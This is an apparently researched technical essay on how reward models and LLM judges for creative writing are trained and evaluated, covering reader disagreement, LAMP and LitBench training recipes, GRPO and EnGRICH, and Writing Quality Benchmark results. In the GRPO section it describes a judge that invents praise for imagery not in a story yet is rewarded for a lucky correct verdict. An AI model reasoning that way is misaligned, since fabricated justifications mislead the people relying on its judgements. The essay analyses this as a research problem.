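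The groups also disagreed about which texts were better. When the AI was prompted but not fine-tuned, the odds ratio for choosing its excerpts on writing quality was 0.13 among MFA-trained readers and 1.82 among general readers. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing an AI excerpt by the odds of choosing a human one. In a two-way choice this is the square of the ordinary odds, so reading the ratios as ordinary odds exaggerates the difference between the groups. Converted to percentages, the MFA-trained readers chose the AI excerpt about 27% of the time and the general readers about 57%. The same conversion gives the 58% and 70% that the researchers report for the fine-tuned AI, which both groups preferred. A reward model trained on the general readers' choices would therefore have learned to favour prompted AI prose that the MFA-trained readers usually rejected.

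These AI models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the preferences may not carry over to newer ones. The gap in agreement is probably more durable, because it appeared with both kinds of AI text.

### A shared standard or many tastes?

The psychologist Teresa Amabile gave the best-known argument for trusting experts in 1982, when she proposed the consensual assessment technique. Under this technique, a work counts as creative to the extent that suitable judges, working independently, agree that it is. Nobody has to define creativity first, but the judges must know the field. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite the technique as a reason for recruiting trained writers for LAMP.

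On this view, disagreement between experts is mostly noise, and averaging over more of them gets closer to a common standard. The strongest support for this here comes from the fine-tuned excerpts, where agreement among the MFA-trained readers was κ = 0.67. A general preference for AI or human writing can't explain much of that agreement, because they chose the AI version only 58% of the time. They must have largely agreed about the particular excerpts. Agreement was much higher than in LAMP, perhaps because two writers' separate attempts differ more than two edits of one paragraph. This counts against the LAMP researchers' expectation that edited versions would be easier to compare than independent responses, although the two studies also differ in text length and judging panels.

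However, agreement among 28 people from leading American writing programmes could reflect what those programmes teach. Judges from a different literary culture might agree with each other just as much but prefer different texts.

The opposing view is that readers want different things, so a single score averages over real differences. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) models readers' preferences as weights on features of the text and finds that groups of readers consistently prioritise different features. It concludes that a universal standard of good writing "may be an oversimplification". The study also sorts readers into two clusters, but this is weaker evidence because the clustering method, k-means, always returns the number of groups the researcher sets.

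When readers are forced to choose between two texts, low agreement can come from strong but conflicting tastes, or from indifference or inattention. To tell these apart, researchers need many choices from each person. The disagreement reflects taste if a person's earlier choices predict their later ones better than the group's choices do, and noise if the person chooses differently when shown the same pair again. Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues created the LiteraryTaste dataset in 2025 for modelling individual preferences in creative writing.

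The two views are compatible if they apply to different groups of readers. The evidence from MFA-trained readers suggests that people with similar training share a standard to a useful degree, at least for whole excerpts. It doesn't support applying that standard to general readers, who in the same study tended to have the opposite preference on prompted AI text.

### How much of a shared preference fits into written criteria?

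If readers share a preference, developers might be able to write it down and have an LLM judge apply it, without training a reward model on thousands of labels. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests how far this works.

Their dataset, CreativePreferences, contains 2.8 million texts, 317 million human judgements and 42 prediction tasks in seven fields: coding, mathematics, law and policy, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. The researchers collected decisions that people had already made, rather than asking anyone to compare texts. They divide these decisions into verdicts by gatekeepers (an editor accepts a paper), selections by experts (a jury awards a prize) and votes by a community. Only about 16 million of the 317 million judgements are individually recorded decisions, reviews and votes. Nearly all the rest are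 totals of votes and other engagement, including 219 million reactions to news organisations' tweets.

The researchers divide a preference into four parts. A program can check the verifiable part. The articulable part needs judgement, but a written criterion can describe it. The third part is shared preference that neither captures, which they associate with tacit knowledge, and the fourth is noise and personal preference. They estimate the first three by comparing models:

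1. The first model uses only the results of programs. For stories, one program estimates the shape of the plot from the paragraphing and the density of verbs.
2. The second adds written criteria that an LLM judge scores, such as whether the rhythm holds when someone reads the story aloud.
3. The third, the full model, is a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained directly on the texts and their outcomes. The researchers trained it with and without the criterion scores and used the better result.

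Language models proposed many of the programs and criteria after seeing successful and unsuccessful texts, and others came from a collection of human-written guidance. The researchers measure each model by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen successful text above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. AUC resembles pairwise accuracy, except that the two texts needn't answer the same prompt. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5.

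For upvotes on r/WritingPrompts, the forum behind LitBench, the AUCs were 0.609, 0.665 and 0.792. Subtracting 0.5 from each leaves 0.109, 0.165 and 0.292. Programs therefore account for 37% of what the full model can predict, and written criteria account for another 19%. The researchers call the remaining 43% the articulability gap. These shares exclude whatever the full model failed to predict, including each voter's personal taste.

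| Fiction task | Programs | With written criteria | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story upvotes, r/WritingPrompts | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 |
| Follower counts, Royal Road | 0.610 | 0.632 | 0.699 |
| Publisher acceptance, Kindle Scout | 0.612 | 0.744 | 0.792 |
| Editor's selection, Wigleaf Top 50 | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.593 |
| Moderators' removals, four forums | 0.551 | 0.606 | 0.889 |

Written criteria and programs together captured at least 85% of the predictable part of preferences in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, but 61–85% in humour, fiction and peer review. The uncaptured share was largest for community votes and smallest for expert selections. It also tended to grow with the number of people involved in a decision (a rank correlation of 0.46 over 28 tasks). Spangher and colleagues see this as consistent with the idea that large groups develop norms that nobody fully states.

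The fiction results make that interpretation less certain. Wigleaf, a list of very short stories chosen by a guest editor, has no gap, but no model predicted the editor's choices well. With 404 selected stories out of 1,568, the full model may have had too little to learn from. The largest gap is for moderators' removals, even though moderators usually enforce written rules. The researchers explain that the written criteria perform worse when forums with different norms are pooled than they do within each forum, so at least that gap doesn't measure only unspoken taste.

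The result for story upvotes is more robust. Increasing the number of criteria from 8 to 144 raised the AUC only from 0.607 to 0.665, with an estimated limit of 0.668. The researchers extrapolate that an ideal LLM judge would add at most 0.031 on any task. Training separate criteria-based models for different subfields didn't close the gap with the full model either, which counts against the idea that the gap comes from mixing groups such as horror and comedy readers. When the researchers removed the influence of 70 variables that might predict votes without reflecting quality, the full model's AUC fell from 0.792 to 0.737, still above the criteria's limit. Using the lower figure reduces the unexplained share from 43% to about 30%.

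Two people who read texts with large gaps often noticed clear writing, a twist or novelty. These qualities are easy to name but harder to define well enough for a judge to recognise. The researchers also generated 7,236 stories and had both models rank them. The criteria-based model favoured escalation, payoff and dialogue, while the full model favoured rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. No readers judged those stories. On real Reddit stories, where success was measured by votes, the full model picked a successful story 6.1 percentage points more often than the criteria-based model (95% interval 1.3 to 10.7).

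The study gives developers a reason to train on readers' choices as well as writing rubrics, but it tells us less about whether individual readers share a standard. The researchers say they haven't shown that the gap is tacit knowledge, and that only their peer-review data let them separate unstated shared preferences from differences between individuals. No expert wrote a rubric for the study, and a good editor's rubric might have captured more than the automatically collected criteria did.

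### Reading a score of 60%, 75% or 80%

*Beyond Correctness* reports that reward models reach 95% on RewardBench, a test that emphasises safety violations, factual errors and instruction-following. A score that high would be implausible for predicting most human judgements of prose, because readers disagree with each other too much.

A score of 60% could be close to the best possible if each label came from one general reader, because the highest achievable score is then between 54% and 64% on prompted AI text. The same score is poor if the labels come from the votes of a large community, because individual differences partly cancel out in vote totals. The full model's AUC of 0.792 on story upvotes shows that much better prediction is possible there.

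A model can score at most 75% against single readers who split 75 to 25 on every pair. That score is also within about ten points of the ceiling that the LAMP rankings imply for a majority of three readers. A model that scored 80% would probably be at or near that second ceiling, though it could have reached that score by learning to rank edited and unedited text in a fixed order.

LitBench and WritingPreferenceBench both leave out many pairs in which neither text is clearly better. This should raise the highest accuracy a model can reach, so 80% on either benchmark is less impressive than 80% on an unfiltered sample judged by the same people.

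Reader disagreement doesn't limit the accuracy a model can reach on Synthetic Mirror, because the labels depend only on authorship. The MFA-trained readers preferred the human excerpt to prompted AI text about 73% of the time, so a model that reproduced one such reader's choices would score about 73% on labels that always favour the human. Experts might choose Synthetic Mirror's originals more often, since acclaimed authors wrote them. But a model that scores far above the experts' rate on such pairs is predicting authorship better than it could by reproducing their choices.

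## How is a reward model trained on these labels?

A reward model usually starts as an existing language model, so it has already learned a lot about prose before it is trained on labels. Developers give it labelled examples, calculate a loss (a number that grows as its output gets further from the label), and adjust its weights to reduce the loss. The form of the examples also affects what the model learns. Developers can use the same edited paragraph to train a model to choose between two texts or to grade a single text, and these tasks need different losses.

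### One LAMP pair, three recipes

One LAMP paragraph, about a driver waiting for a phone call in a storm, scored 3.3 before editing and 7.0 after. In the original, the rain intensifies, "drumming out a rhythm that seemed to match the beat of my heart". The editor kept the rain but cut the quoted phrase. Chakrabarty and colleagues turn an original paragraph and its edited version into training examples in three ways.

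| Recipe | What the model reads | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise (P) | Original, then edit | 2 |
| Pairwise (P) | Edit, then original | 1 |
| Scalar (R) | Original alone | 3.3 |
| Scalar (R) | Edit alone | 7.0 |
| Combined (PR) | All four of the above | As above |

LAMP's 1,282 pairs are split into 1,000 for training, 67 for choosing settings such as the learning rate, and 215 for testing. P and R therefore give 2,000 training examples each, and PR gives 4,000. All three recipes use the same 2,000 paragraphs, so PR's extra examples add no new writing. P includes a reversed copy of each pair to discourage position bias.

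P keeps only the direction of the change, so an edit that raised a paragraph from 5.0 to 5.5 gets the same label as the storm edit. R also keeps the size, though this is only each writer's estimate of their own improvement. R leaves out the writing instruction, so its score can't reflect whether the paragraph followed it.

### Scores and choices from a small encoder

The more successful WQRM models start from ModernBERT-Large, an encoder with about 0.4 billion parameters. An encoder represents each token in a text as a vector (a list of numbers), but doesn't generate text. Chakrabarty and colleagues pool all the token vectors in a paragraph into one vector. They add two small components, called heads, that turn paragraph vectors into a score or a choice, and they train all the encoder's weights.

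The regression head produces the score. It multiplies the paragraph vector by learned weights to get a single number z, and a scaled sigmoid squeezes z into the range from 1 to 10. The simplest function that does this is

score = 1 + 9σ(z).

A z of 0 gives a score of 5.5, a z of −1.07 gives the original storm paragraph's label of 3.3, and a z of 0.69 gives the edit's label of 7.0. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted score and the label, so scoring the edit 6.0 gives a loss of 1 and scoring it 5.0 gives a loss of 4. The predicted score can approach 10 but never reach it, so the model always has some error on the paragraphs by award-winning authors that the researchers later added with a label of 10.0.

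Squared error is only loosely tied to pairwise accuracy. Suppose the model scores the original storm paragraph 5.1 and the edit 5.2. The order is right, and the total squared error is 6.48. Swapping the two scores makes the order wrong but raises the error by only 11%, to 7.22.

The classification head trains directly on the choice. The encoder processes both paragraphs together, with a separator between them, and the head computes the cosine similarity of the two paragraph vectors, which measures how closely they point in the same direction. The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. The loss is 0.11 when that probability is 90%, 0.69 when it is 50% and 2.30 when it is 10%.

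The encoder must read the two paragraphs together because cosine similarity is the same whichever vector comes first. If it read them separately, both orders would produce the same number, and the head couldn't distinguish "1" from "2". When it reads them together, each vector can depend on its paragraph's position and on the other paragraph's content, so training can make the vectors similar when the first paragraph is better and dissimilar when the second is. As a result, a P model can have position bias, and it can't score a single text.

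The PR model's two heads share one encoder, so training on each kind of example also changes the vectors that the other head uses. Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of training can complement each other. PR had the highest overall accuracy of the three ModernBERT models on WQ, but it beat R by less than a point.

### The same examples for a large generative model

Chakrabarty and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 70B to write its preference or score as text. The prompt contains one or two paragraphs and an instruction to answer in JSON, such as `{"preference": "2"}` or `{"score": "7"}`. Training raises the probability of each token in the correct answer.

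This suits P better than R. Squared error penalizes a prediction of 6 for a paragraph labelled 7 much less than a prediction of 1. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the token "7", so putting the rest of the probability on 6 doesn't reduce the loss. The prompt also specifies a whole number, so two paragraphs with labels of 6.6 and 7.4 would presumably both become 7. When scores tie in testing, the researchers pick a winner at random. These problems may help explain why the Llama model trained only on R did no better than chance on WQ.

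Training all 70 billion weights would take a great deal of memory, since the weights alone fill 140 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each. The researchers used QLoRA, which compresses the original weights to 4 bits each (35 gigabytes in total), keeps them fixed, and trains small matrices added alongside them. For example, a matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 has 67 million weights, but two thin matrices of 8,192 by 16 and 16 by 8,192 can adjust it with about 262,000 trainable weights, or 0.4% as many. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest this partial training as one possible reason the much smaller ModernBERT model did better overall.

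They also gave some Llama models reasons for the labels. LAMP contains no written comparisons of the two paragraphs, so two professional writers provided five examples. Each example compared two paragraphs or critiqued one, and quoted from the text as evidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote rationales for the LAMP data in the same way. In one, Claude criticises a paragraph for describing a grieving mother's recovery as "a delicate bloom unfurling in the wake of a harsh winter", and prefers a version that just says she slowly emerged from her grief. The writer who made the edit may have had other reasons for it.

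The researchers tried the rationales in two places:

- **In the output.** The model reads the paragraphs and learns to write the rationale and the verdict.
- **In the input.** The model reads the paragraphs and the rationale, and learns to write only the verdict.

The best Llama result on WQ came from putting the rationale in the input, even though a rationale that opens by calling Paragraph 2 "more concise and direct" practically gives away the answer. A model trained this way could learn to get the verdict from the rationale and ignore the paragraphs, and it would then do badly in testing, where there are no rationales. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite earlier arguments that explanations in either place can make a model less dependent on misleading cues, but they don't test whether that happened here.

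### LitBench's scalar model

Fein and colleagues had no grades to predict, only pairs of Reddit stories and the knowledge of which had more upvotes. Their scalar reward model learns its own scale from the pairs. They add a linear layer to the last hidden state of a language model, which turns the model's internal representation of a story into a single number r, and train all the weights with the loss

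L = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

The loss is the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability that the story with more votes wins. Suppose the model gives a score of 1.2 to the winning 50-word story, about the woman singing in the shower, and 0.2 to the losing entry, about a fight between God and Satan. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31.

| Score gap (chosen − rejected) | Predicted chance that the chosen story wins | Loss | Strength of the correction |
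|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| −3 | 5% | 3.05 | 0.95 |

The last column is the slope of the loss, which equals one minus the predicted probability and determines how strongly a pair pushes the two scores apart. Pairs the model already gets right with confidence have almost no effect, so training concentrates on the pairs it gets wrong.

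Training adjusts the model most on the pairs it ranks wrongly, which is efficient when the labels are reliable. But a mislabelled pair looks like a serious mistake by the model, and the better the model has become, the harder that pair pushes it in the wrong direction. With enough data, the errors partly average out. If readers prefer the first kind of story in 70% of similar pairs, the score gap that minimises the average loss is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, which corresponds to a 70% prediction. The model therefore learns to make less confident predictions where readers disagree, as long as it sees enough similar pairs and doesn't memorise individual ones.

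Each update uses 128 pairs, so one pass through the 43,827 training pairs takes about 342 updates.

### A verdict in one token

Fein and colleagues also trained a generative reward model that reads both stories and answers with a single token, "A" or "B". They randomized the order of the stories and used the cross-entropy of the correct letter as the loss.

Before a language model picks a token, it gives each candidate a raw score, called a logit. If a generative reward model's output is limited to the letters A and B, the probability of A is σ(logit_A − logit_B), which has the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula used with scalar models. A scalar model computes each score from one story, whereas the generative model computes both logits from the whole prompt, which contains both stories. This lets the generative model compare details of the two stories directly, but its choices can depend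 on the order of the stories or fail to form a consistent ranking.

### Training a judge to reason

A generative model can also write out reasons before its verdict. One way to train it to do this is distillation, in which it learns to imitate a stronger model. Fein and colleagues collected rationales from GPT-4.1 and trained smaller models to reproduce the rationale followed by the verdict. The version of WQRM that includes Claude's rationales in its output is trained the same way.

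When a reward model is trained to copy GPT-4.1's rationales, little of the loss depends on the verdict. If a rationale has 200 tokens, the verdict has one, and every token counts equally, the verdict gets about 0.5% of the weight in the loss. The model can therefore lower its loss a good deal by learning to imitate GPT-4.1's wording without getting better at choosing stories. This may partly explain why copied reasoning lowered accuracy on LitBench, although Fein and colleagues don't test this explanation.

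The alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the judge writes its own reasoning and earns a reward if the verdict matches the label. In this setting the judge is itself the policy. The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which works in four steps:

1. The judge writes several assessments of the same pair, each with reasoning and a verdict.
2. A program gives each assessment a reward, for example 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for an incorrect one.
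3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. The result is the assessment's advantage. (The original version also divides by the group's standard deviation.)
4. An update makes the tokens of assessments with positive advantages more probable and those of assessments with negative advantages less probable, with a limit on how much a single update can gain by changing the probabilities.

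If six of eight verdicts are correct, the average reward is 0.75, so each correct verdict has an advantage of 0.25 and each incorrect one has an advantage of −0.75. If all eight are correct or all are incorrect, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair. This happens often with a good judge. When each verdict has a 90% chance of being correct, all eight are correct 43% of the time.

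The two approaches can be combined. According to *From Coarse to Fine* (Ren, Pan and colleagues, 2026), *Writing-Zero* (2025) trains a generative reward model for writing by first filtering the preference data, then having the model copy reasoning traces, and finally applying GRPO.

*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a weakness of rewarding only the verdict. GRPO gives every token in an assessment the same advantage, so when the verdict is correct, it reinforces all the preceding reasoning, including any that is false. This matters less in mathematics, where bad reasoning rarely produces the right number, but a judge that guesses between two stories is right half the time. It can praise imagery that isn't in the story and still choose correctly, and training then makes it more likely to invent imagery again.

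### *EnGRICH*: rewards for the critique as well as the verdict

Li and colleagues keep GRPO but also reward the content of the judge's critique. They train on 60,000 preference pairs, 12,000 of which have human-written critiques. The rest have only a label.

During training, a second system called MetaCritic works alongside the judge. One part of it reads a pair and lists the key points that a good critique should cover. The other checks the judge's critique against the list and marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. With m matched, u missing and e incorrect points, the critique's score is

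q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e).

If a list has five points, a critique that gets three right and leaves out two scores 6/8, or 0.75. One that gets three right and misstates the other two scores 6/10, or 0.60, so misstating a point lowers the score more than leaving it out.

The judge's reward is −1 if its answer has the wrong format, 0 if the verdict is incorrect, and 1 + λq if the verdict is correct, where λ sets the weight of the critique score q. Li and colleagues reward good critiques only when the verdict is also correct, because a judge rewarded for critiques alone might learn to raise its MetaCritic scores at the expense of its verdicts. The λq term also makes groups in which every verdict is correct useful for training. These groups provide no training signal in ordinary GRPO, but here the better critiques still have a positive advantage.

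When every verdict in a group is incorrect, the judge revises one randomly chosen assessment. It sees MetaCritic's list and markings but not the correct answer, so it can't simply copy the answer. If the new verdict is correct, the revision replaces the failed assessment, and the judge learns to produce it from the two responses alone. However, there are only two possible verdicts, so a revision can still be correct by luck and receive a reward of at least 1 however bad its critique is, which is the problem the method was meant to solve.

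MetaCritic learns its standards indirectly from the 12,000 human critiques. Another language model, Qwen3.7-Max, first turns the critiques into lists of key points, and MetaCritic learns to write similar lists without seeing a critique. The part that writes the lists keeps training alongside the judge. On pairs with human critiques, it gets a higher reward when its list ranks the judge's critiques as the human-derived list does, and on the remaining pairs, when critiques with correct verdicts score higher than those with incorrect ones.

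The method seems to work as intended. In a test with the larger judge, removing the critique reward raised the share of correct verdicts that came with unreliable critiques from 17% to 26%, according to GPT-5.5, which compared the judge's critiques with human ones. But the human critiques all come from HelpSteer3, a preference dataset that covers many tasks and languages, while LitBench's story pairs have only labels. MetaCritic therefore has to learn to judge fiction from critiques of mostly other kinds of text and from which story in each pair Reddit votes favored.

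### Labels from missing requirements

Ren and colleagues use a new source of labels that doesn't require anyone to compare the texts. They train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, with the same Bradley-Terry loss as LitBench.

The researchers start with writing instructions that contain several requirements, such as a request for a humorous 300-word product announcement with a rhetorical question and a particular closing sentence. A response to the full instruction becomes the better text. To get the worse text, they drop some requirements, such as the question and the closing sentence, and use a response to the shortened instruction. The reward model then learns to score the better text higher under the full instruction. The 13,221 instructions for their wider training project come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The language model DeepSeek-R1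 extracts the requirements.

This is another implicit label, and it can be wrong. A response may happen to be about 300 words long when the instruction didn't ask for that, or miss the limit when it did. Such mistakes appear to be uncommon. The researchers used the same method to build test rankings of up to five responses, and human annotators ranked the responses in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.957.

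However, the annotators were instructed to rank responses by how many requirements they met, and to put this ahead of general impressions such as fluency and coherence. The agreement therefore shows that the labels measure compliance with instructions. A dull announcement with the right closing sentence should rank above a funny one without it. Users want this for many practical tasks, and some requirements do concern tone or rhetorical devices. But the method cannot label which of two texts is better when both meet all the requirements, which is the comparison that LAMP's editors and WritingPreferenceBench's annotators were making. Ren and colleagues also built W²Bench, a benchmark that tests reward models on requirements in the same way, so a high score on it also measures compliance.

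### What the methods need

| Method | Human judgement used in training | Starting model |
|---|---|---|
| WQRM, encoder version | 1,000 edits with before-and-after scores, by trained writers | ModernBERT-Large, about 0.4 billion parameters |
| WQRM, generative version | The same, plus five example rationales for some models | Llama 3.1, 70 billion |
| LitBench models | 43,827 story pairs, labelled by Reddit votes | Mostly 1 to 8 billion |
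| *EnGRICH* | 60,000 pairs, 12,000 of them with written critiques | Qwen3 with 4 billion or Gemma 3 with 12 billion |
| Requirement-level model | No preference labels | Qwen2.5, 7 billion |

LitBench uses about 44 times as many pairs as WQRM. WQRM could plausibly need fewer because an edited pair has fewer irrelevant differences than two separate stories, and a trained writer's decision is probably less noisy than a small margin of upvotes. But we can't infer from this ratio how many vote-based pairs one expert edit can replace, because the two projects trained different models for different kinds of text, and neither varied the type of label while keeping everything else fixed.

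The approaches also take different amounts of new work. For LAMP, trained writers had to rework every paragraph, whereas Reddit's readers had already voted, so Fein and colleagues only had to filter the results. *EnGRICH* falls in between, since it needs critiques for a fifth of its pairs. Li and colleagues varied the number of critiques from zero to 12,000 and found that more critiques helped and that even the smaller numbers brought gains.

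Fein and colleagues give the most detailed account of the computing they used. They trained on one machine with eight Nvidia A40 graphics cards (GPUs), each with 48 gigabytes of memory. Training took about 3 hours for models with 1 billion parameters and up to a day for those with 8 billion. The whole project, including failed runs and the tests of LLM judges, used an estimated 500 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one card running for one hour).

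They don't specify how many cards each run used, but training all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model with their settings needs at least two, because the weights, the gradients and the optimiser's records take up roughly 64 gigabytes, more than one card holds. A day-long run would therefore use between 48 GPU-hours on two cards and 192 on all eight. Three day-long runs on eight cards would exceed the project's total, so a typical large run probably used well under 192 GPU-hours. A university group can afford a run anywhere in that range. Li and colleagues used 32 H20 processors for training, partly because reinforcement learning requires the judge to write several critiques for every pair.

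WQRM's encoder should take far less compute to train than LitBench's largest scalar model. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of text. In one pass, the PR recipe processes about 1.2 million words (six readings of a 200-word paragraph for each of 1,000 pairs), and LitBench processes about 48 million. LitBench's largest scalar model also has about 20 times as many parameters, so one pass takes around 800 times as much compute.

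For a developer picking the best of many drafts, the compute needed to run the model may matter more than the compute needed to train it. A scalar model can rank 20 drafts by reading each one once. A model that only compares pairs needs 19 comparisons to find a winner by knockout, or 38 if it sees each pair in both orders, and each comparison means reading two drafts. Writing a critique each time, as *EnGRICH*'s judge does, takes more compute still. MetaCritic adds none at this stage because the judge is used alone after training.

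## How do trained models and LLM judges compare on the Writing Quality Benchmark?

In 2025, Chakrabarty and colleagues tested their trained models on WQ alongside several existing systems. Most of the LLM judges worked zero-shot, meaning their prompts contained no solved examples. The existing systems also included Skywork-8B-v0.2, a general-purpose reward model that had reached 93% on RewardBench, and Pangram, which estimates whether AI wrote a text, not how good the text is. The researchers treated the text Pangram rated more human as its choice.

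| Model | Art or Artifice | Style Mimic | Synthetic Mirror | LAMP-test | LM Arena | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WQRM (PR) | 80.6 | 67.3 | 99.8 | 72.6 | 51.0 | 74.3 |
| WQRM, R variant | 80.6 | 59.3 | 100.0 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 73.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, best version | 80.5 | 43.0 | 100.0 | 74.9 | 52.8 | 70.2 |
| WQRM, P variant | 54.2 | 67.0 | 99.5 | 71.2 | 46.8 | 67.7 |
| Pangram | 72.6 | 47.3 | 100.0 | 56.5 | 48.4 | 65.0 |
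| o3 | 85.4 | 67.5 | 67.7 | 41.4 | 59.6 | 64.3 |
| Skywork | 68.1 | 34.0 | 90.3 | 54.2 | 55.8 | 60.5 |
| GPT-4o, five examples | 68.8 | 67.3 | 39.5 | 40.3 | 55.5 | 54.3 |
| o1 | 67.4 | 68.7 | 25.8 | 39.8 | 56.7 | 51.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.9 | 47.3 | 31.5 | 39.2 | 57.0 | 46.0 |
| GPT-4o | 56.2 | 47.7 | 7.5 | 37.8 | 55.4 | 40.9 |

According to the paper's abstract, most of the existing systems, including leading reasoning models, "barely outperform random baselines". This is true of o1, at 51.7%, but GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 did worse than random, averaging less than 50%. The description doesn't fit o3, which averaged 64.3%. The researchers also name DeepSeek-R1's 57.0% as the best result on LM Arena, although their table gives o3 59.6%. They probably added o3 late and didn't update the text.

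WQRM leads o3 by 10 points, and all of that lead comes from two datasets. WQRM is 32 points ahead on Synthetic Mirror, where the human text always counts as better, and 31 points ahead on LAMP-test, which comes from the same corpus as its training data. The two are level on Style Mimic, and o3 scores higher on the other two datasets.

### Why GPT-4o preferred the imitations

Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's score of 7.5% on Synthetic Mirror to LLM judges' known tendency to prefer AI-generated text. In their example, the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux describes a dinner in Tours where she and her father were treated with contempt because they weren't fashionable customers. In the AI version, the narrator states that this was "the precise moment when social class became visible to me". The LLM judge preferred the AI version and praised it for capturing the speaker's "evolving realization".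 LAMP's editors might well have marked the narrator's statement as unnecessary exposition.

GPT-4o must have favoured AI prose in general, because a bias toward its own writing can explain only part of the result. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote half of the imitations, and GPT-4o's accuracy of 7.5% means that it chose the human text in 42 of the 560 pairs. Even if all 42 were pairs with a Claude imitation, GPT-4o would still have preferred Claude's paragraph to the original in 85% of the 280 Claude pairs.

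The origin of that taste is less clear. Post-training, which turns a raw language model into an assistant, is known to push a model's writing towards familiar phrasing, and it might push the model's taste in the same direction. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) tested this by following models through post-training as both writers and judges. Their writing changed far more reliably than their taste for predictable writing. The same study cites recent work in which a judge preferred typical AI style to less predictable human stories. If both findings hold up, judges may have most of this taste before post-training.

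OpenAI's later models were much less prone to the error. Accuracy on Synthetic Mirror rose from 7.5% for GPT-4o to 25.8% for o1 and 67.7% for o3. On LAMP-test, though, the same three models scored 37.8%, 39.8% and 41.4%. The margin of error there is about ±4 points, so all three did worse than chance, meaning they tended to pick the version that professional writers had ranked lower. Length may be the reason, since LAMP's editors often cut text and LLM judges tend to favour longer responses, but this is a guess.

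### What five examples change

In few-shot prompting, a developer puts some solved cases into the prompt ahead of the real question. The model's weights stay the same. With five examples, GPT-4o's mean on WQ rose from 40.9% to 54.3%, but the gain varied a great deal between datasets:

- Synthetic Mirror: 32.0 points
- Style Mimic: 19.6 points
- Art or Artifice: 12.6 points
- LAMP-test: 2.5 points
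- LM Arena: 0.1 points

Almost half of the improvement came from Synthetic Mirror, where the examples made GPT-4o wrongly choose the imitation less often, though it still did so about 60% of the time. Replacing GPT-4o's verdicts on this dataset with coin flips would have raised its score there by 42.5 points, more than the examples did, and the overall mean by 8.5 points.

GPT-4o's improvement on Style Mimic is more impressive, from roughly chance to 67.3%, with a 95% interval of about 60% to 75%. Style Mimic is the only one of the five datasets without AI text, so the examples seem to have helped GPT-4o distinguish between two human-written paragraphs. They also brought it level with WQRM, so training on a thousand professional edits gave WQRM no advantage over a prompted model on these pairs.

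The gain on Art or Artifice is about nine of 72 pairs and could be chance. On LAMP-test and LM Arena, the examples made little or no difference. Chakrabarty and colleagues saw no further gains from adding more examples, and conclude that examples in a prompt aren't enough for strong performance on WQ. That is reasonable for GPT-4o, but they don't report few-shot results for any other model, so we don't know whether examples would have helped o3.

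### The small encoder and the 70-billion-parameter model

When neither model was trained on written rationales, ModernBERT-Large, the encoder behind WQRM, had a higher mean on the benchmark than Llama 3.1 70B with each of the three training recipes (P for choices, R for scores and PR for both). Llama 3.1 70B has about 175 times as many parameters.

| Recipe | ModernBERT | Llama | Llama, rationale in output | Llama, rationale in input |
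|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 67.7 | 57.6 | 67.3 | 70.2 |
| R | 73.4 | 47.9 | – | – |
| PR | 74.3 | 60.6 | 68.9 | 69.4 |

Chakrabarty and colleagues call this result surprising. They suggest the cause could be that they trained only small matrices added to Llama, or the way the loss is optimised, but leave the question to future work. A proper test would change one thing at a time, for example by giving Llama the encoder's regression head and squared-error loss, or by training only small matrices added to the encoder.

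The scores partly support the second explanation. With the P recipe, both models learn to choose between two answers, and the encoder leads by 10 points. With R, the encoder learns from squared error while Llama learns to predict a grade as a token, and the lead grows to 25.5 points. Llama's R version scored exactly 50.0% on both Art or Artifice and Style Mimic, about what a model would score if it usually gave both texts the same whole-number grade. But the loss can't easily explain the 10-point gap on P, so something else is probably involved too.

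Adding rationales to the input closed most of the gap, raising Llama's P version from 57.6% to 70.2%, above the encoder's P version. More than half of that increase came from Art or Artifice, where accuracy rose from 45.1% to 80.5%. The rise on Art or Artifice is too large to be sampling noise if the 72 pairs are independent, but they may not be, because they come from only 12 prompts.

WQRM still leads the best Llama version, 74.3% to 70.2%, but only because it is 24 points ahead on Style Mimic. On the other four datasets, Llama's mean is slightly higher, 77% to 76%. The claim that the small model beat the large one therefore depends on Style Mimic's 150 pairs, in which the acclaimed author's paragraph counts as better by definition.

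Chakrabarty and colleagues claim that the two kinds of training complement each other, based on a comparison of the PR and R variants that depends on the same 150 pairs. On Style Mimic, PR got 101 pairs right and R got 89. That 12-pair difference would be statistically significant only if the two models gave different answers on 37 or fewer of the 150 pairs. R was 3.5 points better on LAMP-test and the two were nearly equal elsewhere, so the evidence for the claim is weak.

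PR and R clearly outperform P on Art or Artifice (80.6% against 54.2%). The stories in that benchmark are several times as long as LAMP's paragraphs, and a P model has to process two at once. That may be harder than scoring each story alone, although both tasks are far from the models' training data.

### Three averages for the same results

WQRM's overall figure of 74.3% is an unweighted mean across five datasets, so one pair from Art or Artifice counts as much as 27 pairs from LM Arena. This makes the figure depend heavily on small samples. If the pairs within each dataset are independent, the 95% interval around the mean is about ±2.5 points, and almost 90% of the variance comes from Art or Artifice and Style Mimic, which together have 222 pairs.

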